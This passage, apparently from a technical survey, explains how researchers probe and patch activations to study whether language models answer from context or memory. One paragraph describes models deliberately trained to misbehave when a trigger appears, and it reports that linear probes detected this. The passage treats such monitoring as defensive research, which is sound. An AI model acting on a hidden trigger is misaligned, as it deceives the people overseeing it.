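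Finally, the probe may be detecting a choice that the model has already made. In Tighidet and colleagues' prompts, the relation token is usually the last token, where the model produces its answer. Layer 15 of Pythia-1.4B's 24 is in the second half of the network, where Fouilhé and colleagues found that the scores of the two answers separate. By then, a classifier could detect whether the leading answer occurs in the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report another difference that may be a consequence of the choice. When Llama3-8B answers from context, its activation vectors between layers 20 and 30 have more of their size concentrated in a few coordinates, though their overall length is about the same. This difference appears after the layers where Zhao and colleagues' probe best predicts the source.

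Tighidet and colleagues could predict which source the model would use from activations at the false object, "Apple", before the model had read the query. Attention at a token excludes later tokens, so the activations there are the same whatever comes next. If the prompt goes on to ask who founded another company, or stops altogether, the signal is still there, even though there is no conflict to resolve. The signal therefore can't be a choice the model has already made. At most, it makes a certain choice more likely if the right question follows.

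The probe could plausibly be detecting surprise. Just before "London" in "The capital of France is London", the model's next-word prediction strongly favours Paris, because France is well known. The activation at "London" may record how far the text departed from that prediction. This would measure the strength of the memory, which is $m$ in the formula $\Delta = c - m$ for two competing answers. A probe that reads $m$ would predict the source quite well even in a model that has no switch.

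A probe at "London" also can't take account of wording that comes later in the prompt. It would make the same prediction whether the prompt continued in question-and-answer format or with "Of course", so it would miss the largest effect in Fouilhé and colleagues' data.

### A toy case with one used and one unused coordinate

It is easy to build a model in which a probe scores well on something irrelevant. Let the activation have two coordinates, $a$ and $b$, each either $+1$ or $-1$. The rest of the model reads only $a$:

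$$\Delta = 4a + 0 \cdot b$$

When $a = +1$, the logit difference is 4 and the context answer is about 55 times as probable as the memory answer. When $a = -1$, this ratio is reversed. Suppose $b$ agrees with $a$ on 95% of the prompts, perhaps because both depend on how familiar the subject is.

A probe on $b$ that predicts "context" whenever $b = +1$ is right 95% of the time. If we reverse $b$ on every prompt and leave $a$ unchanged, the probe's prediction changes on every prompt, but $\Delta$ and every answer stay the same. If we reverse $a$ instead, every answer changes but the probe's predictions stay the same, so it is right only 5% of the time.

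With unlimited data and no restriction on its weights, a probe with access to both coordinates would use $a$, which predicts the answer perfectly. But researchers usually penalise large weights to keep the probe from fitting noise, so the scale of the coordinates matters. Suppose the model stores $a$ at a size of 0.1 and $b$ at a size of 10, and a later layer multiplies the first by 40, which gives the same $\Delta$ as before. To move its score by one unit, the probe needs a weight of 10 on the first coordinate but only 0.1 on the second. If the penalty is strong enough, the probe relies on $b$, even though this lowers its accuracy from 100% to 95%.

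In practice, a probe is likely to put some weight on both $a$ and $b$. Intervening along its whole direction would then change $a$ as well and might change the answer, even though the part of the direction with the most weight has no effect on the answer. The 95% is also a property of the prompts, not the model. In a new set of prompts where $b$ agrees with $a$ only half of the time, the probe is useless, although the model chooses its answers exactly as before.

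### Decodable but unused, and used but hard to decode

Trained networks show the same separation, in both directions. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and has one token position for each patch. An extra position, the CLS token, gathers information from the others and supplies the answer. They trained the model to count one to ten objects in simple images, which it did without error. They then used probes to find where the count was readable, and copied activations from one image's run into another's to find where doing so changed the answer.

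Huang and Chang replaced an object's activation in an image of one object with that object's activation from an image of two. In the middle layers, this swap could make the model answer two, even though a probe could only weakly read the count from patches containing objects. In the last layers, the probe could read the count from those patches with over 90% accuracy, but swapping them no longer affected the answer. The probe could also read the count from the CLS token with over 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but swapping that token changed the answer only in the final ones.

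Two things may partly explain the middle-layer result. The probe was tested on the exact count, while the exchange only needed to change the model's answer from one to two, and a vague signal of "more than this object" might be enough for that. In images with three or four objects, exchanging patches often raised the answer without restoring the right count, which fits a vague signal. Exchanging the CLS token may have had no effect in the middle layers because later layers kept writing the count into it from the patches. The study is small, with one model and 20 pairs of images, but it shows that the exchange can have no effect at the layer where a probe does best.

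A sparse autoencoder expresses an activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned set. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used one with 16,384 features to analyse a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model was instructed to answer incorrectly when judging statements as true or false, and the probe could separate true from false statements almost perfectly. The researchers ranked the features by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to each. Only 22 features appeared in the top 200 of both rankings.

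The researchers then removed features and counted how many answers changed. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings changed 13% of answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%. The probe's score, by contrast, moved far more when they removed the probe-only features than when they removed the shared ones. When they chose features on one half of the data and tested on the other, removing shared features still changed more answers than removing probe-only ones, but the gap was much narrower, at 12.2% and 8.5%.

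The truth probe's direction still mattered to the model, since removing all of it changed 18.1% of answers. Within that direction, though, the features that best matched the probe weren't the ones that most affected the answer, much as in the toy case when a probe puts weight on both coordinates. Selecting features by how active they were as well as how closely they matched the probe worked far better, and 16 features chosen this way changed 17.6% of answers. The probe therefore contained useful information about causes, but its weights alone were a poor guide to them.

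Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, make the stronger claim that a model can hold nearly perfect knowledge it fails to act on. They gave 400 patient descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. Of these, 144 contained a hazard needing urgent attention, and the model's answers flagged 65 of them (45%). A linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 98.2%, so a randomly chosen hazardous case scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 98.2% of the time.

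These numbers overstate the gap. The 45% came from searching the answers for keywords, and a refined search that recognised more phrasings of the same advice raised it to 72.9%. The paper's 53-point gap is also the difference between an AUROC and a detection rate, which are different quantities, so it has no clear meaning.

The probe may not be detecting medical knowledge either. A physician wrote half of the descriptions, which contained 132 of the hazards, while the other half were real patient messages and contained only 12. A classifier that could only tell these two kinds of text apart would reach an AUROC of 83%. The probe scored above 95% even at layer 3, which suggests that wording explains much of its performance. It also predicted the physicians' verdict rather than the model's answer, so it isn't directly comparable to a source-choice probe.

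The study's closer analogue is a direction that separates the hazards the model flagged from those it missed. Adding it to the activations at normal strength corrected 5 of the 79 missed hazards and spoiled 5 of the 65 correct ones, while a random direction corrected 7 and spoiled 7. At ten times that strength it corrected 19 and spoiled 4, but there was no matching random control. A sparse autoencoder found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but raising the 20 most relevant changed no answers. These results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. For this model and task, directions that predicted the outcome gave little or no control at ordinary strengths. Shih and colleagues found something similar in conflict prompts, where they could read the authority signal almost perfectly but intervening on it at any single layer barely moved the choice.

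### Control tasks and removal tests

Some of these problems have partial remedies. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, addressed the worry that a powerful probe may learn a task by itself, whatever the activations contain. They train the same kind of probe on a control task with random labels, which by construction only the probe can learn, and define

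$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

If a probe scores 90% on the real labels and 88% on random ones, its accuracy mainly reflects its ability to memorise. In tests on parts of speech, linear probes were more selective, meaning they had a larger gap between these two scores, than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is one reason most work on knowledge conflicts uses linear probes.

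A control with random labels can't rule out that a probe relies on familiarity, because familiarity is encoded in the activations. A suitable control has to keep the relationship between the labels and familiarity while removing any other relationship between the labels and the activations. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this kind of control for a different confounder, position in the reasoning. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed, and success is more common for states from early in the reasoning. The control shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, so a probe trained on the shuffled labels can learn only how success depends on position. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5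 7B.

The same design would work for the source choice. A researcher could sort the subjects into ten bands by frequency and shuffle the memory and context labels within each band. A control probe trained on the shuffled labels could use only the link between frequency and source. If the real probe scored 87% and the control scored 80%, most of the apparent source signal would come from familiarity. If the control scored 55%, familiarity as measured by frequency could explain very little of the signal. The researcher could do the same with prompt format, the identity of the false answer, or any other confounder she has measured.

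However good the control, it only narrows down what the probe reads. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, and testing that requires changing the activations. Amnesic probing, introduced by Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removes the property that a probe has found and measures what happens to the model's behaviour. For a single direction $w$, the altered activation is

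$$\tilde{x} = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which has no component left along $w$. A property may remain readable from other directions, so researchers often train a new probe on the altered activations, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe succeeds. Elazar and colleagues applied the method to BERT, an earlier language model that fills in missing words, and found that how well a probe could read a property was not correlated with how much the model's predictions depended on it.

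In the toy case, removal correctly shows that the model depends on $a$ and not on $b$. Removing $b$ changes nothing, and removing $a$ sets $\Delta$ to 0, which makes London and Paris equally likely. But removing $a$ doesn't switch the answer from one city to the other, so it doesn't show that $a$ determines which source the model uses.

Removing a direction gives less conclusive results in real models. Barez and colleagues point out that unchanged behaviour doesn't prove the model didn't use the information, because it may hold a second copy or reach the same answer by another path. Changed behaviour isn't conclusive either, since the removal may have damaged something else that lies partly along the same direction. Removing the same number of random directions, matched in size, shows how much damage to expect from the operation alone.

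Familiarity is a problem here too, because a model may well use the strength of its memory to choose an answer. Removing a familiarity direction would then change whether the model answers from memory or from context. The experiment would have found a real cause of that choice, but one that a model without a switch would also have.

### Uses that don't depend on cause

A probe can be useful for monitoring even if it detects a by-product of the model's choice of source rather than the cause, provided it stays reliable. Someone who runs a system that answers from documents may only want a warning when the model is about to ignore them. A probe can give that warning before the first word of the answer, and Zhao and colleagues note that it adds almost no computation, whereas earlier methods asked the model to check a passage sentence by sentence. After finding that they couldn't correct most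 errors, Basu and colleagues also suggest using their probe to flag cases for human review.

Barez and colleagues describe models that safety researchers trained to misbehave when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Simple linear probes detected the triggered behaviour with an AUROC above 99%, although the prompts used to build the probes contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The probes could do this without identifying the mechanism behind the behaviour.

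A monitor has to work at the rates at which memory and context answers occur in use. Tighidet and colleagues tested on equal numbers of each, but in their full data only about one prompt in ten seems to have produced a memory answer. If 100 of 1,000 answers come from memory, a probe that is right 87% of the time on both kinds catches 87 of them and raises 117 false alarms, so fewer than half of its warnings are correct. A monitor also needs testing on the wordings and documents of the system in question, because one that relies on a by-product of the choice between memory and context will fail without any sign if the by-product stops matching the choice.

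Probes are also useful for deciding where to intervene. A model with 32 layers and a prompt of several hundred tokens offers thousands of places to try, and probing them takes much less compute than intervening at each one. The group behind the residual-stream study took this approach in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering* (2024), which treats detecting the conflict in the middle layers as a prerequisite for controlling the model. The result from Tiwari and colleagues supports the approach, since they used a probe together with feature activity to find features that did change the answer. But a researcher who intervened only at the layer with the highest probe accuracy could easily miss the effect. In the counting model, she would have exchanged the object patches in the last layers, where this no longer had any effect, and skipped the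 middle layers, where it could still change the answer.

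## Testing cause by activation patching

In the toy model, removing the coordinate the network used made London and Paris equally likely, because removal set the coordinate to neither of the values it takes in ordinary runs. Replacing the coordinate's value with its value from another prompt is more informative. If the model would answer Paris and we copy in the value from a run that answered London, the answer should change to London. Activation patching makes this kind of replacement in the activations of a trained model.

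### Three runs and a recovery score

The researcher picks two prompts that differ only in the variable she wants to trace. To study the source choice, she might put the same false sentence and the same question in both, but tell the model to follow the text in one and its own knowledge in the other. She then takes these steps:

1. Run the model on the first prompt (the source prompt), where it answers London, and save its activations.
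2. Run it on the second prompt (the target prompt), where it answers Paris, and record the logit difference.
3. Run the target prompt again, but overwrite the activation at one site with the saved activation from the same site. A site is one component at one layer and token position. Everything after it in the network works from the new value.
4. Measure the logit difference again, then repeat for other sites and other pairs of prompts.

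"Source" here means the run that supplies the activation, not memory or context. To make results comparable across prompts, Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, divide the change by the gap between the two unpatched runs:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

Suppose the logit difference is +3 in the source run, −2 in the target run and +1 in the patched run. Then

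$$R = \frac{1-(-2)}{3-(-2)} = \frac{3}{5} = 0.6$$

Before the patch, Paris was 7.4 times as probable as London. Afterwards, London was 2.7 times as probable as Paris, compared with 20 times in the source run. The patch changed the preferred answer but only partly recovered the source run's preference for London. A negative score means the patch moved the model's preference away from the source run's. If the two unpatched runs hardly differ, the score's denominator is close to zero and the score means little.

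Several sites can each score 0.6 because the same information passes through all of them on its way to the output, so a score of 0.6 doesn't mean that a site holds 60% of the mechanism. According to Joshi and colleagues, this kind of experiment supports a claim about how an edit affects the output over a set of prompts, but not a claim that the behaviour has a single location.

A patch can also raise the score by damaging the model's computation, which tends to even out its predictions and move the logit difference towards 0. In the example, going from −2 to 0 would give a recovery of 0.4 even if the patch transferred nothing useful. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, therefore advise checking the two answers separately. If Paris becomes less probable but London hardly gains, damage is a likely explanation.

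They still trust the logit difference more than probability, because adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Measuring probability can also hide components that work against an answer. In one of Zhang and Nanda's tests, the right answer had an average probability of only 0.03 in the target run, so no patch could lower it by more than 0.03 on average.

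### What should differ between the prompts

Patching traces only what differs between the two runs. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompts "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between them finds components that process the person, but not components that recognise a question about political leaders, because those do the same thing in both runs. With conflict prompts, the choice of pair likewise affects which components patching finds.

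| Difference between the prompts | Example | What a successful patch traces |
|---|---|---|
| The false answer | "is London" or "is Madrid" | The identity of the context answer |
| The subject | France or Poland | The country, and with it the memory answer |
| The claim's authority | "definitely" or "according to a rumour" | The source choice, mixed with the wording that shifts it |
| The instruction | "Use the text" or "Use your own knowledge" | The source choice, mixed with the instruction |

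Both prompts should contain the false sentence, because otherwise patching can understate the switch's effect. In the switch formula, $\Delta = s\,c - (1-s)\,m$, suppose $c$ and $m$ are both 4 when the sentence is present. The source run has $s = 1$ and a logit difference of 4. If the target run has $s = 0$ and its prompt contains the sentence, its difference is −4, and patching $s$ alone raises it to 4, a full recovery. If the target prompt lacks the sentence, $c$ is 0, so patching $s$ raises the difference only from −4 to 0, a recovery of just 0.5 even for a perfect switch.

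A second prompt should have the same number of tokens as the first so that the positions correspond, and some researchers avoid writing one by adding random noise to the vectors of the important words. But Zhang and Nanda found that the two methods can give different results for where a model recalls facts. In GPT-2 XL, with 145 pairs of prompts, adding noise produced a clear peak at the MLPs around layer 16. This peak was two to five times higher than the one produced by swapping the subject, which was barely visible.

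Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise breaks the model's internal workings. They tested this in GPT-2 small with sentences like "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", which should end in "Mary". The heads that copy the name put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". When the names were swapped, these heads attended to the other name. After noise, they split their attention between the names, 0.26 and 0.21, a pattern that ordinary prompts didn't produce. Restoring the earlier heads that guide them recovered 1.04 of the logit difference after a swap but only 0.49 after noise. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping also gave sharper peaks. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that results obtained with noise are false, but swapped prompts are the better default because every activation they supply comes from text the model can process normally.

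### Choosing the token and the component

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching the residual stream first, then single MLPs or attention heads. Some residual-stream patches succeed trivially, because patching the differing word before the first layer just replaces that word in the prompt, and patching the final position after the last layer just replaces the finished answer. The layers and positions where the effect begins and ends between these two extremes are more informative.

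*What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (Jumle, 2026) used patching to find where a model reads a fact stated in the prompt. One prompt was "My dog's name is Pepper. What's my dog's name?", followed by the start of an answer, "Your dog's name is". The target prompt had "Rocky" in place of "Pepper". Patching the residual stream at the name's position recovered all of the difference between Pepper and Rocky, while patching it at "dog" in the question recovered none at any layer. The experiment covered 7 facts in two small models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen3.5-2B.

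Patching at the name's position succeeds trivially in the early layers. But it kept working until the final layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and until layer 19 of 24 in Qwen3.5-2B, so these models keep the name at the position where the user stated it and use it in late layers. In the standard account of recall from memory, the subject's position instead comes to hold the answer along with other attributes. A researcher who patched only the subject could therefore find an answer recalled from memory but miss one taken from the context.

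The word "dog" may still matter even though patching its activation had zero effect. As Jumle notes, the activation might hold a pointer to the name's position. The pointer would be the same in both runs, so exchanging it would change nothing. Detecting it would require prompts that put the name in different positions.

The choice of words to swap matters for the same reason. Zhang and Nanda missed most of the heads that write the final name when they changed only the second "John", but they found all three with almost every version of the method when they changed the earlier names.

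### Patching several layers, or one direction

Patching a single layer can fail because the model spreads its computation over several layers, or because later layers write the original information back. Patching adjacent layers together addresses both problems, but the result is harder to interpret. Zhang and Nanda found that patching windows of 3, 5 and 10 MLPs had a peak effect 1.4 to 1.75 times the sum of the layers' separate effects. They recommend trying single layers first and treating a window's result as a property of the whole window.

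Patching a whole activation has the opposite weakness, since it may transfer the source choice along with the country, the prompt format and a half-formed answer. To test a narrower hypothesis, the researcher can exchange only the component along one direction. For a direction $v$ of length 1, the new activation is

$$\tilde{x} = x_{\text{target}} + \big((x_{\text{source}} - x_{\text{target}}) \cdot v\big)\,v$$

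This patch replaces only the activation's component along $v$ and leaves the rest as it was in the target run. Minder and colleagues use this kind of patch to look for a direction that switches the model between memorised answers and context. If patching this component recovers nearly as much of the effect as patching the whole activation, most of what mattered at that site lies along $v$, provided the patch works through pathways the model ordinarily uses.

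### Restoring and disrupting

Patching an activation from a run that shows a behaviour into a run that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Patching in the reverse direction tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree. If the context answer requires both component A and component B, restoring only one fails because the other still has its old value, while disrupting either one breaks the behaviour. If A or B is enough alone, restoring either one works, and disrupting only one has no effect.

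Both arrangements are plausible for the source choice. The model answers London only if a switch and the copying it allows are both present. The two copying routes that Feucht and colleagues found are closer to the second arrangement, since one can partly replace the other. If patching a site leaves the output unchanged, the relevant information may lie elsewhere, which is the interpretation given in *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts. The site may also hold half of what the model needs, or one of two copies.

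Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, trained Pythia-410M on invented countries and capitals, always in statements such as "The capital of X is Y". The trained model could complete "The capital of X is", but it never gave the right answer after "- Capital of X:". They replaced the layer-4 activation at the last token of the failing prompt with the one from the successful prompt, and kept it there while the model generated its answer. This raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. The reverse patch lowered accuracy on the successful prompt from 99.7% to 2.3%.

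The effects of patching were less symmetrical in Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model already answered 60.3% of the failing prompts correctly, and the patch raised this to over 99%, but the reverse patch lowered accuracy on the successful form only from 99.9% to 55.0%. The activation was therefore sufficient for retrieval but often not necessary. Reporting only the first direction would have made the two models look much more alike than they are.

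### Finding out what the patch carried

Jang and colleagues tested whether the last token's activation contained the capital itself by patching in the activation from a prompt about a different country. If the activation contained the answer, the model should have named the other country's capital. Instead, it gave the correct capital for the country in its own prompt 95.1% of the time, almost as often as with a patch from the same fact. Activations from questions about currencies and populations worked nearly as well, at 94.6% and 92.8%. The patch therefore helped the model retrieve an answer without containing that answer.

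A random vector of the same length gave 0% accuracy in Pythia-410M, but this is a weak control. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a random vector lowered accuracy from 60.3% to 0%, so it destroys whatever was working before. The Pythia-410M result could show only that a meaningless vector is useless, and is little evidence about which meaningful vectors would work.

Patching from "The weather today is" was a better control because this prompt names no country but ends in "is", like the successful form. At layer 4 its activation raised accuracy to 73.4%, so much of the original effect came from ending in "is" instead of a colon. By layer 6 its activation had almost no effect (1.8%), while activations from prompts that named a country still gave 70–78%.

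Fouilhé and colleagues found that models given conflict prompts could move from context to memory when the prompt's ending changed from "A:" to "is". A patch between prompts with different endings might therefore reproduce the shift without changing any mechanism that chooses between context and memory. A fairer test keeps the format fixed and takes the activation from a prompt about Poland that the model answered from memory. If the model then answers Paris to the question about France, the patch has transferred a preference for memory, whereas Warsaw would mean it has transferred the answer itself. Paris could also result from a signal that weakens copying for every fact, so that result still needs the separate check on each answer's score.

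Jang and colleagues also show why a control should match the size of an intervention. Adding the average difference between the two forms' activations to the failing form gave 94.5% accuracy. Accuracy was only 1.0% when they first removed from that difference a direction that separates endings in "is" from endings in a colon. Removing random directions that overlapped equally with the difference left an average of 15.1%, so most of the loss came from removing such a large part of the vector. The ending direction mattered more than the random ones, but only by the gap between 15.1% and 1.0%.

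### Following the connections between components

An ordinary patch affects everything after the patched site, whereas path patching limits the change to a chosen route. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as extending activation patching to the connections between components. The researcher gives component B the output of component A from the source run, while every other component that reads A still receives A's output from the target run. Any change in B is then due to its direct connection from A.

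Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to separate two arrangements that look the same under ordinary patching. In one, component A affects the output only through component B. In the other, A affects the output directly, and B takes input from A and strengthens or cancels A's effect. Patching only the direct path from A to the output has an effect only in the second case. For the source choice, the same test could show whether a component that tracks the prompt's authority affects the answer directly or by changing the heads that copy London. There are many possible pairs of components, so researchers usually find the important components first and then test the paths between them.

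Blocking attention is a simpler way to test a connection. The researcher sets the attention weight from one position to an earlier one to zero, which cuts off the information the heads would have carried between them. Jumle used this in Qwen2.5-1.5B to test how "Pepper" reached the answer position. Blocking that position's attention to "dog" had no effect in any window of five layers. Blocking its attention to "Pepper" had an effect only in the last window, where it removed 59% of what the stated name had contributed to the answer (95% interval 41% to 81%). Jumle attributes the rest to other tokens that had already received the name and passed it on. A small effect from blocking one connection therefore doesn't show that the earlier word has no influence on the answer.

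Some architectures don't allow this test. Many layers of Qwen3.5-2B combine all past tokens into a single running state, so there is no separate connection between two positions to cut. Patching the residual stream still works in these layers, which makes it usable for comparing a wider range of recent models.

### Effects that don't reflect the ordinary computation

Some components become active when a researcher disrupts others. In the sentences about John and Mary, removing a head that copies the name causes a backup head to partly replace it. Heimersheim and Nanda report that such compensation made up for about 70% of the lost contribution in an earlier study. At that rate, removing a head that adds 1 to the logit difference would lower the difference by only 0.3. A researcher can detect compensation by comparing the head's direct contribution with the effect of removing it. The researcher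 can also check whether later heads contribute more after the removal, and then remove those heads as well.

Unlike compensation, which makes important components look weak, unnatural activations can make unimportant components look strong. The split attention seen after adding noise is one sign of such activations. Using swapped prompts reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because the patched run combines one prompt's activation at a single site with another prompt's activations everywhere else, and that combination may never occur in ordinary text. Comparing the patched run's attention patterns and activation sizes with those of both unpatched runs can reveal large departures from normal activations, but probably not every small one.

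Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) describe a less visible problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*. A patch along a direction can work through a dormant pathway, a connection that could affect the output but carries no relevant signal in ordinary runs. Let an activation have two coordinates, $p$ and $q$. On prompts that the model answers from context, $p$ is +1, and on prompts that it answers from memory, $p$ is −1, but no later component reads it. Later components do read $q$, which is 0 on every ordinary prompt. The rest of the network contributes $r$:

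$$\Delta = r + 4q$$

Let $r$ be +3 in the source run and −2 in the target run. Patching the whole activation changes $p$ from −1 to +1 and leaves $q$ at 0, so the logit difference stays at −2 and the recovery is 0. Patching only the component along the direction that points equally along $p$ and $q$ splits the difference of 2 in $p$ between the two coordinates, adding 1 to each. This makes $p$ 0 and $q$ 1, so the logit difference rises to +2 and the recovery is 0.8. The direction therefore seems to control the answer, although the site has no influence on the answer in ordinary runs.

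The warning sign is that patching part of an activation recovers much more than patching the whole. A second check is to patch only the part of the direction that can affect later components. Here that part is $q$, which is 0 in both runs, so the effect disappears. Inside an MLP, the researcher can calculate this part exactly because the next step is multiplication by a fixed matrix. The residual stream can't be divided as cleanly because many later components use it in different ways.

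In a published reply, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this definition of an illusion also rejects explanations that most researchers would accept. They attribute the cases that Makelov and colleagues found in practice to how that team trained and evaluated its directions. The dispute does not settle how often dormant pathways mislead real experiments, and the toy case shows only that they can. That possibility is reason enough to compare patching a direction with patching the whole activation before concluding that the direction controls the model's choice.

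### When an intervention has no effect

A null result is informative only if the intervention could have worked. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) used steering to try to change which candidate Qwen3.5-4B would write while reasoning through puzzles. They pushed its layer-20 activations in the direction that raised a probe's preference for a chosen candidate. As a planned positive control, they also steered just before the final answer, where the push should have worked, but it changed none of 400 answers.

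The code was working, because the same push changed the next word in 20 of 400 cases elsewhere. But the method had failed on the positive control, where it should have succeeded, so Han and colleagues called the experiment uninterpretable and drew no causal conclusion. Without that control, they could easily have reported that the model didn't use the information the probe had found.

As an exploratory test, they then patched whole activations at the same layer. They replaced the activation just before the model named one candidate with the activation from just before it named another. The model wrote the other candidate in 70.0% of cases. When the inserted activation instead came from before a different mention of the original candidate, the word stayed the same 98.2% of the time. Noise of matched size also had almost no effect.

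Patching in an activation from a random position produced the other candidate in only 8.6% of cases, but it also cut the original candidate's share from 99.8% to 52.4%. If the researchers had counted only how often the original disappeared, the random patch would have looked about two-thirds as effective as the real one. This kind of damage can inflate a logit difference. The researchers could detect it because they recorded which word replaced the original.

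Even the 70.0% result is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Han and colleagues point out, the activation just before a word has to contain what later layers need to produce that word. Exchanging this activation changed the model's eventual answer in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without a patch, though they had set no limit in advance for what would count as no effect. A late patch at the end of a conflict prompt has the same weakness, since it may transfer "London" after the model has already chosen that answer.

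As a positive control for the source choice, a researcher could patch the false city's position between prompts that name London and Madrid, in early layers where this should change the context answer. If the answer doesn't change to the patched city, her procedure is faulty and she can't interpret a null result at a suspected switch. She also needs a limit on side effects. Jang and colleagues decided to report an intervention as uninterpretable, never as a null, if it changed accuracy on the ordinary statement form by more than 5 percentage points in any training run. The equivalent here would be to apply the patch to prompts where memory and context support the same answer, since neither setting of a switch should change it.

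## Attention heads and neurons that favour one answer

Researchers can test whether a few components decide between London and Paris by measuring or altering them one at a time. If the two answers simply compete, a head should add to $c$, the support for London, or to $m$, the support for Paris, and altering it should change only that term. If a component acts as a switch, it should move the two terms in opposite directions for any fact. Most studies recorded only the final answer or the difference between the two scores, so they rarely separate $c$ from $m$. They still provide useful evidence about how far an effect carries over to other facts and what the model answers when the intervention fails.

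### A memory head for geography

Yu and colleagues used their balanced sample of 200 prompts to calculate how much each of Pythia-1.4B's 384 heads contributes directly to the logit difference. Many heads' contributions varied between batches of prompts, but some heads consistently favoured the same kind of answer. They then multiplied a head's output, $h$, by a factor $\alpha$ and tried different values of $\alpha$ on the same prompts.

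The strongest effect came from head 7 of layer 15 (15.7), which favours memory. Setting $\alpha$ to $-0.7$ raised context answers on the full set of 62,992 prompts from 26% to 86.2% and cut memory answers from 43% to 4%. Answers that matched neither city also fell, from about 31% to about 10%, so the intervention didn't just replace memory answers with nonsense.

A factor of $-0.7$ reverses the head's effect, which changes the answer more than removing the head would. Suppose head 15.7 normally lowers the logit difference by 2. Removing it would raise the difference by 2, but reversing it raises the difference by 3.4, because the head now adds 1.4 in favour of London. The model probably never produces such a value on its own. The 86.2% therefore measures how far this head can push the answer, which may be much further than it does in ordinary use.

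Pushing the model towards memorised answers worked less well. Strengthening head 15.7 raised their share only to 50%. *Summing Up the Facts*, a 2024 study of a small set of facts, found that recall combines several distinct mechanisms whose contributions add up, none of them sufficient alone. If recall generally works this way, amplifying one contribution may not be enough to outweigh an answer copied from the context. Yu and colleagues suspect that the MLPs, which they did not modify, limit the effect.

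To find out what head 15.7 contributes, the researchers examined the product of its value and output matrices, which determines what the head writes when it attends to a given token. They split this product into its main directions and listed the vocabulary tokens that each direction favours. Many were geographical, while the corresponding list for a context head was not. They conclude that head 15.7 supplies geographical information rather than favouring true answers in general.

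The head's behaviour on other facts also suggests that it is part of $m$ for one kind of fact. When the same factor was applied on CounterFact, whose facts cover many subjects, the model gave fewer context answers instead of more. It also gave fewer memory answers, and more answers that matched neither. A switch between context and memory should have worked for companies as well as for capitals.

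The effect of a country's frequency gives weaker support for the same interpretation. Reversing the memory head removed this effect, but strengthening a context head did not. Competition predicts this, since adding to $c$ leaves $m$ as dependent on frequency as before. But only 4% of answers still came from memory after the reversal, which left little room for frequency to have an effect.

### Heads that suppress the copied word

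In GPT-2 small, the heads that favour memory do so mainly by suppressing the context answer. Ortu and colleagues found them by calculating each head's contribution on prompts such as the one that credits the iPhone to Google. Attention contributed more than the MLPs to the difference between the two answers, and the first five layers contributed almost nothing. A few heads in layers 7 to 10 strongly favoured "Google", the context answer. Two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, accounted for about 70% of the attention heads' total contribution against "Google".

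All of these heads attend mainly to the word "Google" in the false sentence. The heads that favour the context answer copy the word, while heads 10.7 and 11.10 lower its score. These two heads do little to raise the score of "Apple", which in their output is below the average for their layers. Earlier research on GPT-2 small, using text with no knowledge conflict, had found that the same two heads suppress copying in general.

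Removing both heads cut memory answers from 4.13% to 0.65%, so most of the few memory answers in ordinary runs depend on these heads. Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention that the heads pay to "Google" by five, and memory answers rose from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, doing the same to three heads raised memory answers from 30% to 50%. Ortu and colleagues multiplied the weights after the softmax step, so any weight above 0.2 became greater than 1, which no head can produce normally. Removing heads is therefore better evidence of what they usually do.

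Dotsinski and colleagues found several problems when they repeated the experiment. Ortu and colleagues had meant to keep only facts that each model could recall, but GPT-2 small ranked the true answer first on just 5,179 of its 10,000 prompts. When Dotsinski and colleagues filtered the prompts properly, they got a similar result, with memory answers rising from 304 to 2,722 out of 6,098.

The kind of fact affected the results more than the filter did. Over half of the original prompts concern cars or computers, and most of those ask which company makes a product whose name begins with the company's name, such as "Honda Aviator". After the intervention, the true answer won more often than the false one in only three domains (cars, computers, and internet and telecoms). In the others, the false answer from the context still dominated. A likely explanation is that once the heads suppress the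 false answer, "Google", the model can copy "Honda" from the product's name, so many of the new "memory" answers may not come from memory.

Changing the prompt to a question gave a clearer view of what the two heads do:

| GPT-2 small, 4,329 questions | Memory | Context | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 2,158 | 2,171 | 0 |
| Attention to the false answer × 5 | 2,751 | 175 | 1,403 |

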